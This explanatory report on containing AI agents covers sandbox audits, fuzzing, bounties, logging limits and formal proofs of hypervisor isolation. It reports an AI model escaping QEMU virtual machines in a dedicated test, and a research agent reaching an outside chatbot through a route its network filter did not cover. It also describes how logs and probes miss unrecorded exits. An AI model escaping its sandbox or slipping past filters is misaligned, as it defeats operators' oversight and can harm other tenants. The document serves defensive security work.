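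The set-up favoured the agent in some ways. Dinaburg ran it on the host and gave it remote access to the virtual machine, because a crash would probably have interrupted an agent running inside. This gave the agent a chance to cheat, although Dinaburg could check the final attack for signs of that. The host's protections against processor flaws were also switched off. The agent tried to exploit this but got no reliable result, and the escapes relied on software flaws.

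**Attacker skill.** The model in Dinaburg's test had only one task, to escape, and it could build, debug and research anything. It worked on the last escape for about 12 hours, with little help except restarts when the machine crashed. A coding agent poses a much weaker threat when it misreads a request, or when an attacker has to persuade it through a planted comment during a short task. Anthropic's record is more useful for judging those everyday cases than Dinaburg's test, which is a better guide to capable agents determined to escape. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so operators can't count on such attackers staying rare.

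The first two results depended on flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. Debian had a fix for the first, but Dinaburg hadn't installed it. For the second, the current Debian 12 packages still lacked the fixes, one of which nobody had labelled as a security fix, so even an operator who had installed every Debian 12 update would have been exposed. The last escape combined one flaw that had been fixed elsewhere with three that were unknown when the agent found them. Faster updates would have removed one of those four, and the agent might have found a replacement.

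**Device count.** Dinaburg had removed unneeded features from QEMU before the last attempt, but the agent still escaped. Removing them helped a little, because one flaw the agent found in QEMU's display code was useless on a machine without a display. Firecracker, which has far fewer devices, was the only monitor the agent did not get through. This was a single trial on one computer, and Dinaburg acknowledges that more time might have changed the outcome. Flaws in the host's kernel still let the agent crash the whole machine, which on a shared server would stop every other customer's work.

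The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, introduced Dinaburg's findings with the words "It won't work". That is fair if it refers to containing a model of this kind in an ordinary virtual machine, but too strong for virtual machines in general, given the Firecracker result.

Dinaburg did not test gVisor, Bubblewrap or the Apple and Microsoft hypervisors that Anthropic uses, so the test does not contradict Anthropic's history. But it weakens the conclusion Anthropic draws from that history, that components have earned trust by surviving years of attack, because QEMU is older than Firecracker and did worse. Anthropic's advice to avoid writing one's own security software still makes sense, since a new proxy would face the same attacker after less testing. When an operator chooses among established components, the amount of code exposed to the agent and the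 speed of updates may matter more than age.

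## What can an audit establish about a sandbox?

In Dinaburg's test, an AI model escaped from QEMU, which had been in use for more than twenty years. That one escape showed that the boundary could fail. The single trial of Firecracker ended without an escape, which is much harder to interpret. In any kind of audit, finding a flaw proves that it exists, but the value of finding none depends on where the auditors looked, how hard they looked and how skilled they were.

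Operators and developers can examine a sandbox before they rely on it through code review, configuration checks, fuzzing, attack exercises, bug bounties and outside assessments. They can also examine it while it runs through start-up probes, alerts and logs.

### Reading the code and the settings

Code reviewers read what the programmers wrote, so they can judge whether a design makes sense and consider inputs that no test has tried. But they easily miss errors that arise only when two distant pieces of code interact. In July 2026, Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the security firm STAR Labs, disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel's network packet scheduling code that let an ordinary local user become root. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, the flaw was years old and came from mismatched locking around data that two pieces of code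 shared. Lee, who had never worked on the kernel before, found it with the help of AI after experienced kernel developers had missed it in years of review.

A configuration check compares the current settings with the intended policy. For ana's container, it would list the mounts, Linux capabilities, sockets and network access. It can reveal in a few seconds a Docker socket that someone mounted to get a tool working, but it can't detect flaws in the software that applies the settings, so a container exposed to the runc flaws of 2025 could have passed.

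### Fuzzing the kernel

Fuzzing can find errors without anyone having to guess where they are. Syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer from Google, generates short programs made of system calls and runs them on a test kernel. It records which kernel code each program reaches, keeps the programs that reach new code, and varies them to reach more. Syzbot, a service that runs syzkaller continuously on the newest kernel code, reports the bugs it finds to kernel developers. It has reported more than 13,500 since 2017, according to *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025), a conference talk by one of syzbot's engineers.

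The median time to find a bug was 51 days, and a quarter of the bugs took more than 291. These figures leave out bugs syzbot has yet to find, so flaws last longer than this. Many bugs also remain unfixed after syzbot reports them. In Nogikh's figures for 2025, developers fixed 52% of the bugs syzbot found within a week, but only 24% of those it took more than a year to find.

Syzbot now also tests proposed changes before developers merge them. It follows 11 kernel mailing lists, including the one for KVM. A full test of one set of changes takes three hours. This testing produced 105 findings between August and early December 2025. Syzbot skips about 13% of incoming changes because it can't determine which version of the kernel they belong to.

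A fuzzer mostly detects crashes and memory errors. If a mistake in a permission check let ana's tests open her SSH key, the kernel would return the file without crashing or corrupting memory, and syzkaller would move on to its next program without reporting a bug.

Syzkaller also can't test code that its programs don't reach. KVM is hard to test because a guest that runs random instructions tends to break before it does anything interesting. In *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025) describe replacing the random instructions with a fixed program inside the guest that carries out the fuzzer's commands, which lets syzkaller test features such as nested virtualisation. The team also publishes reports of the kernel code that syzkaller has reached, so an auditor can look up what the fuzzing missed, which few other kinds of audit allow.

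### Paying people to break in

In an attack exercise, people or AI models try to get past the sandbox's limits. This tests the whole system against an attacker who adapts, but only for as long as the exercise lasts. One failed attack is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, one entrant could not get an exploit of OpenAI's Codex working in the time allowed, according to the contest's organiser, Zero Day Initiative (2026). By the end of the contest, entrants had broken Codex three times, each in a different way, as Security Point Break (2026) reported.

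A bug bounty widens the search for flaws by paying outsiders who report them. Google has rewarded break-ins to its container service since 2020. Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit* later reported that every successful entry up to then had been a container escape through a flaw in the Linux kernel. After 42 kernel exploits, Google started a separate programme called kernelCTF, with rewards of up to $133,337 (Google, 2023). A complete escape from a KVM virtual machine can earn $250,000 from Google, according to SecurityWeek.

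The number of rewards paid is a poor measure of the number of flaws. When kernelCTF's main target ran Linux 6.1, Google paid only for the first exploit of each kernel version on that target and changed the version every two to four weeks. The target could therefore yield at most about 26 rewards a year, however many flaws the kernel had. Google had also switched off io_uring there, so flaws in that code couldn't earn a reward.

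gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that its developers normally assign a public identifier only to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary, are specific to gVisor and don't require control of the sandbox's configuration. If an operator mounts Docker's socket in a gVisor sandbox and an agent uses it to start a container outside, the developers don't count this as a flaw in gVisor. This policy is reasonable, but operators can't infer anything about their own mounts from gVisor's vulnerability record.

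In August 2026, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million over two weeks for breaches of its agent sandbox, a Firecracker microVM behind a network filter on the host. Vercel required a live demonstration and assumed that attackers already controlled the guest's kernel. Its chief technology officer had earlier tested the sandbox with an open-weight model without safeguards. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test approaches and wrote a fuzzer. The bounty covered the network filter as well as the microVM, but it had not made the filter secure, because Smalley reported an unpatched flaw there in October.

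A reward may go unclaimed because nobody can break the sandbox, because those who can prefer not to report it at that price, or because nobody is reading the reports. SecurityWeek (2026) found that AI-assisted reports had overwhelmed some organisations and that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, had stopped accepting new submissions.

### What NCC Group reviewed at AWS

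An outside assessment brings in people who didn't build the system, but the client usually decides what they examine. In late 2022, AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review the design of Nitro, the system beneath its cloud servers. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, assessed seven statements by AWS, including that its employees have no way to log in to the machines that run customers' servers and that it always logs access to its administrative interfaces. They concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

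Redford and Kuan based their assessment of Nitro on interviews with its engineers and on AWS's documents. They did no hands-on testing and say they can't confirm that the implementation matches the design. The hypervisor, the firmware and the Nitro Cards were outside the scope.

NCC Group's review provides no evidence about the hypervisor, which an operator needs to judge whether an agent could break out of its virtual machine. Liguori, writing for AWS in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, said that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims". That is accurate for the seven statements, which concern AWS's own staff and software, but a customer could think it also covers isolation between customers. For isolation between customers, AWS used mathematical proof, with a verified component that AWS (2026) dates to this year.

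The review did cover matters that a test of the hypervisor would miss. For example, Redford and Kuan looked for an emergency route around the access controls in the design and found none. They also checked that administrative credentials expire quickly and that quotas limit how many machines one misused credential can affect.

### Probes and alerts during use

A sandbox can have excellent components and still start with the wrong settings. A start-up probe tests for this by attempting something that the sandbox should prevent. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes an agent system that makes four such attempts before it contacts the model:

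- write a file on the host;
- read a known file on the host;
- connect to a forbidden network address;
- use `/proc` to reach the trusted process that carries out the agent's actions.

If any attempt succeeds, Parallax refuses to start. It also logs the results, so an investigator can later check whether these limits worked when a session began. The probes can catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as a sandbox that continues without Landlock because the kernel doesn't support it.

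Four attempts test only four routes. A probe that reads a harmless system file won't reveal that ana's SSH key is readable through another mount. An attempt can also fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. On a laptop with no internet connection, the forbidden connection fails even if the sandbox allows it. An operator can rule this out by first running the same probe outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. A probe at start-up also can't detect later changes to settings.

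It also matters which process runs the probes. In Parallax, the process that talks to the model runs them, but a different process, with full access to the host, carries out approved commands. If Parallax approves `pytest`, successful probes therefore don't establish any limit on what the test code can reach.

Alerts continue after start-up, but only for behaviour that someone has described as suspicious in advance. They miss harmful actions that look like normal work. Staff can also misjudge a correct alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

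### What a log can prove

Logs help an operator reconstruct what happened, provided that nobody has altered them. Parallax links its log records in a hash chain. A hash function turns data into a short value, and it is infeasible to find different data with the same value. Each record's hash also covers the previous hash:

```
h1 = SHA-256(start, record 1)
h2 = SHA-256(h1,    record 2)
h3 = SHA-256(h2,    record 3)
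```

If someone alters record 2, its hash no longer matches h2. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recompute h2 and every later hash, so the operator should sign the latest hash with a key that the agent can't reach, or store a copy of it on another machine. An auditor can then establish that the records up to that hash are the ones the logging program made, in the original order, with none missing.

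Suppose ana's proxy has a complete, signed log that contains one connection, to the package server. The log proves that the proxy recorded this connection, but it can't prove that there were no others, because the proxy doesn't record traffic that bypasses it. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot through a route that its network filter did not cover. Even a flawless log of that filter's decisions would not have included the connection.

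The auditor can conclude that nothing happened beyond what the log shows only if they know that every route out of the sandbox passes through a program that records it. But that is a claim about the sandbox's isolation, which the auditor wanted the log to confirm. Tracekit Box makes the claim easier to believe by giving the microVM only recorded exits, but it doesn't record what programs do inside the microVM. A program that escaped to the host could use unrecorded exits, and the log would still pass every check.

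### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose an operator runs 300 attack trials and none of them escapes. Let p be the chance of an escape in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
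```

For 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, a series of 300 trials would include at least one escape more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that.

An escape rate of 1% would be alarming for a tool in constant use. Over the next 100 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To lower the upper bound on the escape rate to one in a million, the operator would need about three million trials without an escape.

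All this assumes that future runs resemble the trials. That might be true if the danger came from random faults, but an adversary chooses the inputs. If one program in a billion can escape, a test of 300 randomly chosen programs will almost certainly find no escapes. An attacker who knows which program works will run that one, and may escape almost every time.

Fokou's own tests of Parallax show how the formula can mislead. The tests sent 280 harmful requests directly to the part of Parallax that approves actions, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of them, and the strictest blocked them all. For the strictest, the formula gives a bound of 3/280, or about 1.1%. But the requests are a chosen set of known kinds of attack, not a random sample of what attackers will try. Parallax's code is also public, and the bound doesn't apply to someone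 who reads it and writes a request to get past the checks.

Trials are also evidence only about the kernel version they ran on, and an update can introduce a flaw that none of them could have found. Syzbot's median of 51 days suggests that many such flaws would outlast a monthly update cycle. The operator could keep the old kernel so that the trials still apply, but that is usually worse, because the old kernel would still have flaws whose fixes are public.

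The agent may also become more able. In the prompt injection tests by Kurakin and colleagues, weaker attackers failed in all 15,000 tries against Gemini 4 Argon, which put an upper bound of 0.02% on their success rate per try. At that rate, another 150 tries per scenario should succeed in at most about 3% of the 100 scenarios, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13%. The tries also weren't independent, because the attacking agents shared notes. Since a more able attacker can succeed where weaker ones failed, a sandbox that held against last year's model needs new trials.

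### When two layers fail together

Operators often add a second layer in case the first fails. If each layer fails in 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of attacks (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If the failures are not independent, the second factor is instead the chance that the second layer fails *given that the first has*, which may be much higher than 1%.

The host's kernel enforces both Bubblewrap's namespaces and a seccomp filter, so a single kernel flaw can defeat both layers. Suppose each layer fails in 1% of attacks, and half of those failures come from such flaws. Both layers then fail together in about 0.5% of attacks, fifty times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. Adding Landlock would not reduce that 0.5% if the same flaws also defeat Landlock.

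gVisor's layers are more distinct, and its developers don't count a takeover of the Sentry alone as an escape. A flaw from October 2026 shows the benefit. According to stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, it let an attacker run code in the Sentry's process, which the host's seccomp filter and namespaces still confined.

Layers that share no code can still fail together, because they face the same attackers. Suppose 99% of attackers can't defeat either layer and the other 1% can defeat both. An auditor who tests each layer separately will measure a failure rate of 1% for each and may multiply them to predict 0.01% for the pair. The true rate is 1%, because every attacker who defeats the first layer can also defeat the second. Real attackers are less neatly divided, so a second layer usually helps, but nobody can calculate how much from separate tests. It is better for testers to attack both layers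 in sequence, or to start already past the first layer, as in Vercel's test, which assumed that attackers controlled the guest's kernel.

### What auditing can find that a proof may not

An audit can examine the system that will actually run, including its kernel, its processor and the mounts the user specified, whereas a proof covers a model of that system. If someone later adds `--privileged` to the container, the proof may remain correct for the model even though the container has lost most of its isolation. A configuration check would find the change at once.

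Auditors can also question what the system is supposed to do. Proving that Cowork's proxy correctly enforced its list of approved domains would not have revealed the leak through Anthropic's own service, because the mistake was in the list itself.

Some software, such as Linux with its tens of millions of lines of code, is also far too large to prove correct with current resources. Syzkaller can start testing a new part of the kernel once someone has described the system calls that lead there, and each bug it finds is useful even if most of the kernel remains untested. Tests can't establish properties that must hold in every possible run, such as noninterference, which means that secret state never affects what an unauthorised observer sees. But an operator who needs Linux on the host has no complete proof to use instead.

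Wide use provides evidence that no test laboratory could, because millions of users try combinations of hardware, settings and programs that nobody planned. It is best at revealing flaws that interrupt people's work, such as crashes, because people report them. A flaw that lets a program reach something it shouldn't may go unnoticed until an attacker looks for it, which helps explain why heavy use had not exposed the runc flaws.

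## What does it take to prove that isolation holds?

Unlike testing, a proof can rule out every attack that is possible in a mathematical model of the system. To build one, engineers describe the machine, specify what the software should do and translate the code into mathematics. They then prove that the code meets the specification, and that any software meeting the specification isolates its tenants from one another. AWS has done this for the Nitro Isolation Engine, a part of the hypervisor beneath some of its newest cloud servers.

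### A machine with four pages of memory

Suppose a server has four pages of memory, numbered 0 to 3, each a block of 4,096 bytes. It runs two virtual machines, guest 1 and guest 2, and its hypervisor keeps a table for each guest listing the pages that guest may use. A simple model of this machine consists of the pages' contents, the two tables and one rule: when a guest reads an address, the processor looks it up in that guest's table and returns the data, or stops the guest if the table has no entry.

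This model leaves out the cache where a real processor keeps recent translations. Suppose the hypervisor takes page 3 from guest 1 by deleting the table entry, then gives the page to guest 2. If the old translation is still in the cache, guest 1 can read guest 2's data. This can't happen in the model, so a hypervisor proven to isolate its guests there could still leak data on a real processor.

*verified pt*, a project that verifies page-table code in Rust, includes this cache in its hardware model. Like every other proof about software, its proof still assumes that real hardware behaves as modeled.

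A specification describes what each operation should do, but not how. The toy hypervisor might have an operation called `give`:

```
give(guest, page):
    if page is free:
        fill page with zeros
        make guest the owner of page
        return OK
    otherwise:
        change nothing
        return Error
```

Without "change nothing", a version of `give` that returned the error and also wiped guest 1's table would meet the specification.

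The real function works on bytes and arrays, so a proof about it also needs a mathematical model of the code. For C, Trustworthy Systems' *AutoCorres* describes a tool that produces such a model inside a proof assistant and proves each of its translations correct. The tool can handle the source code of seL4, a verified kernel. But a proof about source code still relies on the compiler to produce machine code that does the same thing. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, avoided relying on the compiler by proving properties of the machine code in the messaging app Signal's software library, which required a model of the processor's instructions.

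### Matching the code to the specification

Suppose the code for `give` keeps an array called `owner`, in which 0 means that a page is free. Here are both descriptions of a call that gives page 3 to guest 2:

| | Before | After `give(2, 3)` |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Page 3 is free | Guest 2 owns page 3, which is full of zeros |
| Code | `owner[3]` is 0 | `owner[3]` is 2, and 4,096 bytes are 0 |

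The proof starts with a definition of when a state of the code matches a state of the specification. It then shows that if the two match before an operation, they also match after it, for every guest, page and starting state. So if the states match when the machine starts, they will match after any sequence of operations. This relationship, called refinement, means that the code does only what the specification allows.

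If the programmer forgot to check the page number, `give(2, 7)` would read beyond the end of the array. The specification has no page 7, so nobody could complete the proof until the code was fixed. Attempting a proof often exposes bugs this way. Asterinas' *Towards Practical Formal Verification for a General-Purpose OS in Rust* (2025) reports that verification uncovered a race condition that might have freed part of a page table too early. The project wrote 6,000 lines of specification and 2,000 lines of proof for about 2,000 lines of executable code. At the time of the paper, it had verified 11 of its 14 priority targets.

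### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. AWS used one called Isabelle/HOL. The article *Isabelle/HOL*, which is about that choice, explains that proof assistants typically let only a small part of their code create a theorem. The rest, including tools that search for proofs automatically, must pass every step through that core. A bug in a search tool can waste the user's time but can't turn a false statement into a theorem.

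People have to guide much of the proof because proofs are harder to automate in a more expressive logic. Powerful automatic solvers exist for Boolean logic, which has only AND, OR and NOT. Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, which can express most of mathematics but has no fully automatic prover. Verus, the tool that Asterinas used, relies more on an automatic solver, which its users then have to trust.

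Checking a finished proof is much quicker than writing one. Isabelle could check AWS's proof, which was then about 250,000 lines long, in half an hour on an ordinary laptop.

Isabelle can't check whether the specification describes what people want. If the specification left out the line that fills the page with zeros, Isabelle would still accept a proof that matching code was correct, and guest 2 would receive whatever guest 1 had left in the page. Proving isolation therefore also requires a proof that the specification itself isolates the guests.

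### What one guest can learn about another

Take an observer o, such as guest 2. Two states of the machine, s and t, look alike to o if everything that o can see is the same in both, whatever else differs. Noninterference is the following property, in which `~o` means "looks alike to o" and an arrow is one step of the machine:

```
if    s ~o t    and    s → s'    and    t → t'
then  s' ~o t'
```

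If s and t differ only in guest 1's secrets and guest 2 still can't distinguish them after the step, the secrets have not affected anything guest 2 sees. Each step starts from the states the previous step produced, so a property that holds for every step also holds for a run of any length.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates the property with two machines, A and B. Each has a public register, which the observer can see, and a private one. (A register is a small storage location in a processor.) Suppose both run this program:

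```
if private == 1:
    public = 1
```

| Machine | Private, before | Public, before | Public, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The machines look alike before the program runs because both public registers contain 0. Afterwards the public registers differ, and an observer who sees a 1 knows that the private register contained 1. The program leaks the private value by using it to choose a branch, without ever copying it. If the second line were `private = 0`, both public registers would stay at 0 and the property would hold.

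Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs, so a tester who watches only one can't see a violation. In machine B, the public register changes from 0 to 1, but many harmless programs would also make that change.

The same test detects when `give` fails to clear a page. Suppose guest 1 shuts down and leaves a password in page 3, "apple" in state s and "grape" in state t. Guest 2 can't read page 3 yet, so the two states look alike to it. If `give` hands over the page without clearing it, guest 2 sees "apple" in one case and "grape" in the other, and the proof fails. If `give` clears the page first, guest 2 sees zeros in both cases.

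Refinement can reintroduce a leak if the specification is too loose. If a specification allows an operation to return any number, code that returns the private register's value satisfies it, because that value is a number. Whoever writes the proof has to remove this kind of freedom from the specification or prove separately that the code doesn't misuse it.

### Integrity and permitted flows

Noninterference for guest 2 protects guest 1's secrets but not guest 1's data. A hypervisor that let guest 2 overwrite guest 1's memory with zeros would reveal nothing to guest 2, yet it would destroy guest 1's work. Integrity rules this out:

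```
if    a step by guest 2 takes s to s'
then  guest 1's private state is the same in s and s'
```

In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a message announcing AWS's proof to other researchers, Mulligan (2025) describes the proof's integrity result as showing that the private state of one virtual machine stays the same when an operation modifies another.

Absolute secrecy would make a virtual machine useless. A guest that sends a network packet reveals the packet's contents, and a guest has to reveal the number 3 to start its third virtual processor. AWS's confidentiality theorem therefore allows certain declassified information to leave a guest.

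In effect, such a theorem compares only states in which the released information is the same. If guest 1 asks for processor 3 in state s and processor 4 in state t, the hypervisor may see a difference. If guest 1 asks for processor 3 in both states, the rest of its private memory must not affect what the observer sees.

A reviewer has to read the list of permitted flows as carefully as the theorem. If the list included a guest's whole memory, the proof would be easy to complete but wouldn't guarantee the guest any protection.

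### Separation kernels, seL4 and SeKVM

John Rushby introduced the term "separation kernel" in 1981 for a minimal operating-system component that divides a computer into isolated compartments. Other software decides which compartments to create and what resources each gets, and the kernel only enforces the boundaries. Rushby wanted each compartment to behave as if it had its own computer, connected to the others only by known communication lines. He proposed a way to prove this, but a proof for a complete, practical kernel came only decades later.

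Researchers first tried to verify smaller systems and parts of larger ones. *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020) cites a 2006 verification of data separation in an embedded system and 2009 work on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor.

The landmark result is the 2009 proof of seL4, a microkernel from NICTA, an Australian research organisation. A microkernel stays small by leaving jobs such as device drivers and filesystems to ordinary programs, and seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that this code refined an abstract specification. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, the first proof was about a quarter of a million lines long, or nearly 30 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

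That first proof established functional correctness, meaning that the kernel did what its specification required, but not that the specification isolated programs from each other. The team proved integrity in 2011 and confidentiality in 2013. Both results depend on how the operator sets up the system, because seL4 controls access with capabilities like those of Dennis and Van Horn. If the operator gives two programs a capability to the same memory, the kernel will correctly let them share it.

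seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code, *Isabelle/HOL* reports. They still test the parts that the proof doesn't cover and some assumptions that they can't express in the logic. This is good evidence that the method works, though for a kernel far smaller than Linux.

In SeKVM, presented in 2021, Li and colleagues at Columbia University split Linux's KVM into a small trusted core and a much larger remainder, which includes the rest of the host's kernel. The core controls the guests' memory and registers. The remainder still schedules guests and runs devices, but it lacks the privileges to read guests' private data.

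The team proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of guests even if an attacker controls the rest of the hypervisor. The core had about 3,800 lines of code, and the proof, written in the Coq proof assistant, took about two person-years. Guests have to encrypt their own network and disk traffic because the untrusted part of the hypervisor handles it. The team showed that it is possible to verify the isolation of an existing hypervisor without verifying all of its code.

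AI has since made long proofs much easier to write. Agents built by Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google used the proof assistant Lean to write about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal's library. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 software libraries.

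Those proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, but if the checker is sound, people only need to read what the proofs depend on. For Signal, this was about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. The system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it proves the approved specification, so an agent can't succeed by proving an easier statement. These projects verified libraries, which don't manage page tables or switch between guests as a hypervisor does, so their cost is only a rough guide to the cost of verifying one.

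### AWS moves isolation into a smaller component

The Nitro Hypervisor, which AWS introduced in 2017, was hard to verify because AWS had not designed it for proof and because it contains device drivers and business logic as well as the code that isolates virtual machines. AWS therefore wrote a new, much smaller component in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that handles only isolation. AWS then changed the rest of the hypervisor so that it could no longer access guests directly.

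The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, what resources they get, when they run and when to move them. For anything that touches a guest's state, it has to make a hypercall, which is a request to more privileged software. Suppose it wants to give more memory to the virtual machine that runs ana's agent. In outline:

1. The Nitro Hypervisor chooses the memory and makes a hypercall to the engine.
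2. The engine checks the request, for example to ensure that no other guest owns the memory.
3. The engine clears the memory and adds it to the second set of address tables, which translate the guest's physical addresses into the host's.
4. The engine returns the result, and the guest can use the memory.

An attacker who took over the Nitro Hypervisor could refuse to run ana's virtual machine but, if the engine works correctly, couldn't read her source code from the guest's memory. This is Rushby's division of labour, and SeKVM's design is similar. Mulligan names both seL4 and SeKVM as inspirations.

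### How AWS proved the engine correct

AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust called μRust ("micro Rust"). It leaves out features that make proofs harder, such as dynamic dispatch, in which a program decides as it runs which version of a function to call. AWS defined the meaning of μRust directly in Isabelle's higher-order logic, so a μRust function becomes a mathematical object that people can prove theorems about.

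Each function has a contract, made up of a precondition that must be true before the function runs and a postcondition that must be true afterwards. AWS proved total correctness, which means that a function started in any state that meets its precondition will finish in a state that meets its postcondition.

In one of Amazon Science's examples, a guest's virtual processor sends the engine a request to turn that same processor on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the engine returns the error "AlreadyOn". The contract also requires everything else in the system to stay the same. Even this simple case needs a long specification, because several other checks must pass before the engine reaches this point.

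**Separation logic.** Low-level code uses pointers, and two pointers may lead to the same memory, so a write through one can change what the other finds. AWS wrote its contracts in separation logic, which has a symbol, `*`, for statements about separate pieces of memory. In the usual notation, `{P} c {Q}` means that code c takes a state that meets P to one that meets Q. The logic then has this rule:

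```
from        {P} c {Q}
conclude    {P * R} c {Q * R}
```

Let c be code that clears page 3, and let R describe ana's project in page 1. Proving that c turns page 3 into zeros using only that page is enough to conclude that R still holds and ana's project is unchanged, without examining page 1 or any of the server's other memory.

**Weakest preconditions.** To prove that code meets its contract, AWS used a method that starts from the desired result and works backwards. For each operation, it calculates the least restrictive condition under which the operation is safe and leads to that result. Suppose x and y are whole numbers, neither of them negative:

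```
requires:  x <= 100 and y <= 100

t = x + y           # t can hold numbers up to 255
buffer[t] = 0       # buffer has entries 0 to 199
```

The last line is safe only if t is below 200. Before the addition, x + y must therefore be below 200, which also keeps t within its limit of 255. The contract allows x and y both to be 100, so the proof fails. Of the 10,201 pairs the contract allows, only this one goes wrong, so random tests could easily miss it. The programmer can add an entry to the buffer or tighten the contract, but every caller would have to meet the tighter contract.

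AWS wrote software to automate most of this reasoning. The seL4 team had built a similar tool for applying weakest-precondition rules, according to university course slides by Sewell, Tanaka and Sison.

AWS presents its results as four properties:

| Property | What it excludes | Basis of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and integrity | Unauthorised reading or changing of a guest's private data | Noninterference and the separate integrity property |
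| Functional correctness | Any behaviour that the specification doesn't allow | Contracts for μRust functions |
| Absence of runtime errors | Failures that would stop the engine, such as using a missing value | Follows from total correctness |
| Memory safety | Errors such as writing past the end of a buffer | Follows from total correctness |

For confidentiality and integrity, AWS wrote a second, higher-level specification in which each hypercall is a single step, and connected it to the contracts by refinement. But hypercalls can overlap in practice, because Graviton5, the AWS processor on which the engine runs, has 192 cores, and several may need the engine at once. Locks have to keep these overlapping operations from interfering with each other. According to Mulligan, AWS proved the lock code with two other tools, Iris and Verus. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno,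 2026) also describes Amazon's use of Verus on key components of the engine.

AWS also continued to test the engine by turning its specifications into runnable programs and checking the real system's behavior against them. These tests can reveal a mistake in the model that the proof assistant would have accepted.

### Which operations the proof covers

AWS announced the engine in December 2025, when its models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines. Wheatley (2026) reported on 10 June 2026, in *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd*, that the engine had become generally available with the first Graviton5 servers, the M9g and M9gd types. By then the models and proofs had grown to 330,000 lines. Customers can't turn the engine off on these servers.

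AWS's published descriptions of what it has proved differ in scope, and the line count doesn't show what the proof covers. In December, Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Saidi's description in June was narrower, covering the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine.

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in the summary of a 2026 conference talk about the project, give the most exact list. The proof covers:

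- the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines;
- guest power management, such as turning virtual processors on;
- various utility hypercalls;
- some of the engine's handling of aborts, which occur when the processor can't complete a guest's memory access or detects certain hardware errors.

AWS plans to extend the proof to PCI device management, which covers devices such as disks and network cards, and to the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a guest when something needs its attention. Device management matters for isolation because many devices can read and write memory directly. Until that proof is complete, customers have to rely on AWS's testing and review for those parts of the engine.

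Saidi writes that AWS's isolation properties are assured "across all possible system behaviors", but elsewhere limits the claim to events that the verification covers. The narrower claim is the accurate one. Calling the engine verified is also more precise than calling the whole Nitro Hypervisor verified. The rest of the hypervisor doesn't need its own proof as long as the engine can stop it from reaching guests' data.

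### What AWS had to assume

Saidi says the proof assumes, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to AWS's white paper for details.

The first assumption is necessary because AWS proved properties of the engine's source code, while the server runs machine code. A compiler error could remove a check that the proof relies on. Chaudhuri and colleagues' method would avoid this assumption but would require a detailed model of the processor's instructions.

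The hardware assumption is broader. The processor has to apply the address tables as its documentation describes, including when it caches translations. AWS's model of the Graviton5 architecture and its definition of μRust also have to be accurate. Mulligan states explicitly that memory safety, termination and the absence of runtime errors hold only if the modelling assumptions are accurate.

### Who outside AWS can check the proof

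An outsider with the complete proof files could rerun Isabelle's check, which would remove most of the need to trust AWS's reasoning, and spend their time reviewing the definitions, the permitted flows and the assumptions. Without the files, customers have to trust AWS's account of what it proved.

AWS has published parts of the work. AWS Labs' *AutoCorrode* contains the open-source definitions of μRust, the separation logic and the proof automation, with small examples that anyone can run. It also includes an AI assistant that can check its suggested proofs with Isabelle before showing them to the user. These are the tools AWS used, but they do not include the engine's own code and proofs.

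PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, scheduled a tutorial on the engine where some outsiders could work with selected examples from the project. It allotted an hour to proofs about Rust code and an hour to confidentiality. The tutorial could help other specialists judge AWS's methods, but it was not an inspection of the whole proof.

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists the engine's white paper under "Independent Validation of Our Claims" and describes it as open for public review. AWS wrote that paper, so it is documentation, not independent validation. The same slide lists NCC Group's review, but that review dates from 2023, three years before the engine's release.

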